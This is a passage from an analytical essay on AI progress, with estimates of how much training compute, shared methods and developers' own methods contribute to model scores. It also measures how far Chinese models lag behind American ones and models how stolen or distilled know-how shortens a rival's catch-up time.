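so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score. By the same method, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times.

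Across all 809 models, training compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores. Developers' own methods explained 14 to 34 percent, depending on the sample, and nearly half of the variation in the full sample remained unexplained. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

Compute mattered much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30 to 85 percent, and they divided the rise in log-odds like this:

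| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods that spread through the industry | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2, enough on its own to account for a larger improvement than the actual one between the two models. In a related calculation, compute's share of the top model's performance rose from 77 to 88 percent. The researchers summarise this as 80 to 90 percent.

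Methods mattered more for small models. In January 2023, a major developer needed about 10²³ operations to reach a corrected score of 15 percent. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached the same score with a fiftieth as many. Shared methods and developers' own methods contributed about equally to that reduction.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to keep a lead at the frontier without more computing power than its rivals. They also found that some developers stayed more efficient than others, which they take as a sign that know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume.

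### Why the 80 to 90 percent figure can mislead

The figure describes how the frontier advanced over about two years, and the gap between two developers at one moment can have quite different causes. Suppose a leader has ten times a rival's training compute and methods that are three times as efficient. Its effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by efficiency, is 30 times the rival's. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for

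ln 10 / ln 30 = 68 percent

of the lead and methods for 32 percent. If the leader had only twice the rival's compute and the same methods, the methods would account for 61 percent. A study could therefore find that compute drove nearly all progress at the frontier even if most of one company's lead over another came from secrets.

The study's estimates are least certain for the companies whose secrets matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't publish their training compute, so the researchers used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models. OpenAI is estimated to be about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the margin of error runs from no advantage to a several-hundredfold one. The central estimates make OpenAI two to five times as efficient as DeepSeek, depending on which models are in the sample. These figures are useful only as a starting point for guessing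 what OpenAI's methods would have been worth to DeepSeek.

The study's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5 looks too high. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which xAI released several months later, at 5 × 10²⁶. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute as the study assumes, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still most of the 2.5 total. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures and still found that scale was the main source of frontier progress.

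Some of the "secret sauce" is distillation. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" among the things the developer effect covers, and the two developers with the largest effects, Nvidia and Microsoft, both relied on teachers. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining what was left to imitate the original. The study's figure for Minitron seems to cover only the retraining. Training the original took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, several times what the 2023 model needed to reach the same score. So the fiftyfold saving applies only to a developer that already has a good teacher.

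The sample is also smaller than it looks, because 770 of the entries are versions of 211 underlying models. The main results come from one test, although a set of difficult mathematics problems gave similar results, with compute accounting for about three-quarters of frontier performance.

The data also stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which use much more computing power while they answer. When the researchers added ten such models, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

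### Reasoning models and training compute

Epoch AI's data include reasoning models up to December 2025. They come with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of tests into one scale. The index treats a model's score on each test as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − b)))

where c is the model's capability, b is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this to indexes whose makers choose the weight of each test by hand.

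| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Grok 4 used about 100 times as much training compute as Alibaba's model but scored only two points higher, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for training compute alone to explain these scores.

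Alibaba's model also scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had trained with almost the same compute and released for anyone to download. OpenAI may have held back its best methods from that model, and Alibaba may have trained on the outputs of American models, in which case its compute total leaves out the compute used to generate them. But the comparison provides no evidence that Chinese developers were using their training compute badly in 2025.

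Secrets and computing power are also hard to separate in principle, because companies used computing power to discover some of their secrets. Developers find better methods by running experiments, and a company with more chips can run more of them.

### How many months is a better method worth?

A copied method that makes training more efficient works like a larger cluster of chips. Suppose a rival's effective compute is E now and grows by a factor of g each year. To reach some higher level, E*, it needs

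ln(E*/E) / ln g years.

If it copies a method that multiplies its effective compute by k, it starts from kE instead. The time it saves is

ln(E*/E) / ln g − ln(E*/kE) / ln g = ln k / ln g years.

If we assume k = 3 and g = 5, this is 1.10 / 1.61, or 0.68 years, about eight months. The study of 809 models implies that shared methods alone multiplied efficiency by about 3.5 a year. If a rival kept up that pace and also increased its physical computing power fivefold each year, g would be 17.5.

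| Gain in efficiency, k | g = 3 | g = 5 | g = 17.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.6 months | 5.2 months | 2.9 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 8.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 17 months | 9.7 months |

A given secret saves more time for a rival whose computing power is growing slowly. Export controls on chips could therefore make stolen methods more valuable, because a rival that can't buy three times as many chips would gain more from a method that has the same effect as buying them.

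The formula assumes that performance depends only on effective compute and that the rival can use the method immediately and as effectively as its inventor. It also assumes that the gain doesn't overlap with gains from methods the rival already uses. Two methods that each double efficiency may not quadruple it together, because they may remove the same waste.

The saving disappears once the rival would have found the method by itself. If that would have happened T months after the theft, then for a level that the rival reaches t months after the theft, the speed-up is the smaller of

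12 × ln k / ln g and T − t.

Suppose a stolen method would save a rival eight months, but the rival would have found it or read about it after six anyway. A model that benefits at once arrives six months early. One released four months after the theft arrives two months early, and one released after six months or more arrives no earlier than it would have without the theft. Useful training methods have sometimes spread through the industry within months, as Muon did, so how soon the rival would have learned the method anyway may matter more than how much time it saves.

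The formula can also convert an advantage in chips into time. GPT-5 had about 14 times the training compute of Alibaba's model. If both developers had used equally good methods, that advantage would have given GPT-5 a lead of 11 months at g = 17.5 and about 20 months at g = 5. The actual lag was much shorter, so unless the compute estimates are far off, Alibaba must have made up the difference in some other way.

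### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to late 2025. It measured the lag on a given day as the time since the best American model scored no higher than the current best Chinese model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. The 14-month lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

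The gap in points narrowed faster and then widened again. SCSP, reading Epoch AI's chart by eye, puts it at about 26 points in September 2023. A later comparison in the same report gives the scores of Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, which gives a rough way to turn points into months:

| | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Months, at 14 points a year |
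|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 142 | 139 | 3 | 2.6 |
| November 2025 | 154 | 145 | 9 | 7.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 163 | 158 | 5 | 4.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 accounts for the small gap in January 2025. American developers then released several stronger models in quick succession.

In spring 2026, the estimated lag was still fairly long. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on nine tests in five fields, including two with unpublished questions. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of 6 to 12 months.

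Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one ranking of web-page programming and reached the top group in broader rankings. But scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3, below the 158 in SCSP's report. The lower score placed K3 between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the lag at four months or more, with a best guess of six. Raschka's December estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro was shorter, at 93 days.

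Other observers expected the gap to widen. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

The measured gap depends a good deal on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, where programming and work by AI agents make up more than half of the score, scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. CAISI judged in July that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 lagged behind the American frontier overall, although the model had just topped a world ranking for programming by agents.

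The size of a lead can also depend on whether it is measured in months or points. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, but eight points behind, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The measures differ because progress comes in jumps. If a leader releases a much stronger model the day after a rival catches up, the rival is one day behind but many points behind. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the same discrepancy can appear in comparisons between the United States and China.

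All of these lags measure how long ago an American model reached the level that a Chinese one has now. Chinese models may take longer to reach the current American level. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, has an ECI score of about 161 by scaling01's estimate. If past trends continue, Chinese models will match it in March 2027, 11 months after its release. For the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, taken separately, the forecast is just under nine months. American developers may also have better unreleased models, which would make the real lag longer.

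### Why percentages make the gap look small

News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. In July, ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent and called that the lowest on record, though the Stanford figure had been lower six months earlier. These percentages evidently come from different tests, so they don't form a trend.

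Even on a single test, the gap in scores can shrink while the advantage behind it stays the same. Suppose a leader always has ten times a rival's compute and the two use equally good methods. With the β of 0.79 from the study of 809 models, their scores would be:

| Leader's score | Rival's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 31 percent | 19 points |
| 90 percent | 80 percent | 10 points |
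| 99 percent | 98 percent | 1 point |

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a measure has an upper limit, two developers' scores on it must eventually converge, even if one developer's effective compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader may stay ahead permanently.

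The right measure depends on what the model is used for. For answering school examination questions, 98 percent accuracy may be as good as 99. But a user who runs thousands of steps in a row will notice that the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. Under a common scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute.

### Why a narrowing gap does not reveal its cause

Chinese developers might have narrowed the gap by distilling American models, but they hired experienced researchers, read published papers and improved their own methods as well. They also built larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, so computing power could explain part of its improvement. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, acknowledges that test scores alone cannot separate these causes.

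Following may also be easier than leading, because a follower can see which directions worked. Some tests are public and easy to practise for, so developers may improve their scores faster than their models' general ability. The measured gap also shrinks if American developers delay releases for legal or safety reasons, even if Chinese developers make no extra progress.

scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the timing. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The blogger did not think this was a very good way to date large-scale distillation, partly because the analysis followed the two Chinese companies that had improved fastest.

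K3's uneven results are also hard to interpret. A model that is excellent at building web pages but weak at advanced mathematics might have learned from American models' code, or its developer might just as easily have concentrated on what customers pay for.

### A model of a rival that learns from the leader

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long the United States and China could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI before one of them could break it and gain a decisive lead. In his model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap with the leader each month.

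The simplest version assumes constant speeds. Let G be the gap in points, r the leader's pace in points a month, s the pace the follower could manage alone, and d the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Each month the leader adds r to the gap, while the follower takes away s through research and d × G through diffusion:

change in G = r − s − d × G

The gap stops changing when this equals zero, so it settles at

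G = (r − s) / d

Suppose the leader gains r = 1.2 points a month, while the follower gains s = 0.9 points from its own work and a fraction d = 0.05 of the gap through diffusion. The gap settles at (1.2 − 0.9) / 0.05 = 6 points. Diffusion then adds 0.3 points a month to the follower's own 0.9, so the follower matches the leader's pace and stays five months behind. If d doubles to 0.10, the gap settles at 3 points, or two and a half months.

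The value of r is close to the real trend of 14 ECI points a year. The values of s and d are only illustrations.

The gap takes time to settle. From a starting gap G₀, it follows

G(t) = (r − s)/d + (G₀ − (r − s)/d) × e^(−dt)

which means that half of any difference from the final gap disappears every 0.69/d months. After d rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the gap takes about seven months to fall from 6 points to 4.5. If diffusion stopped completely, the gap would instead grow by 0.3 points a month. After a year it would be 9.6 points, and the follower would be eight months behind instead of five.

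The formula also shows why the size of the gap can't tell us how much the follower learns from the leader:

| Follower's own pace, s | Diffusion rate, d | Final gap | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 6 points | 25 percent |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 6 points | 50 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 3 points | 25 percent |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 3 points | 12.5 percent |

A follower that does three-quarters of the work itself can end up as far behind as one that does half. If the gap narrows from 6 points to 3, know-how may be leaking twice as fast, or the follower may have bought more chips and improved its own research.

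If the speeds were constant, the gap would move steadily towards its final value. The measured gap between American and Chinese models instead fell from 26 points to 3, rose to 9 and then fell to about 5, so either the speeds changed or individual releases moved the gap by several points.

Gan's full model lets research speed up as computing power grows and as AI models become better at research. He sets d at 10.6 percent a month, so diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan did not measure these numbers but chose them to match two judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts: that the follower starts six months behind, and that it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely.

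The answer depends heavily on these two guesses because diffusion fades as the gap closes. If the leader stopped, a follower relying on its own research would catch up in about the time it was behind. A follower relying on copying would take longer, because it would slow down as less remained to copy. In the version with constant speeds, if catching up takes 12 months, the initial share of diffusion is 58 percent for a follower that starts eight months behind, 80 percent for six months and 94 percent for four.

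Cutting off diffusion helps the leader less than one might expect from the 81 percent figure. In Gan's model, halving diffusion (d) lengthens the 12-month catch-up time by only 2.9 months, because the follower's own research keeps accelerating. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for restrictions on chips, adds 1.3 months. The calculation ignores what either policy would cost and whether it would work, so it doesn't show that protecting secrets is better than restricting chips.

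The assumption that diffusion closes a constant fraction of the gap is also doubtful. It implies that a follower gains most when it is furthest behind. The East German estimates suggested the opposite, as the theory of absorptive capacity would predict.

### How could anyone measure the diffusion rate?

To set d, researchers would need to know how fast Chinese developers would improve without any American know-how. They could start with each developer's computing power and the efficiency of its methods, then work out which of those methods came from abroad. Training the same model with and without distilled data would measure the effect of distillation, but not of hiring, papers or theft. Researchers could also compare when American and Chinese developers first used particular methods, though the companies keep many of those dates secret.

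The value of d also determines how quickly the gap returns to normal after a jump, but errors in test scores make that speed hard to measure. If the gap tends to shrink faster when it is large, the pattern could reflect diffusion or just errors in the scores. For example, if a Chinese model's score is two points too low one month and accurate the next, the gap appears to close by two points without any diffusion. The ECI scores of leading models have margins of error of several points, about as large as the gap itself.

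A sudden change in access would be more informative. If American companies stopped most distillation while everything else stayed the same, the growth of the gap would show how much distillation had contributed. But in late 2026 the crackdown on distillation coincided with export controls on chips, so either could cause a slowdown in China. Comparing Chinese companies that had relied heavily on American models' outputs with those that had not might separate the two effects, but outsiders don't know for certain which companies relied on them.
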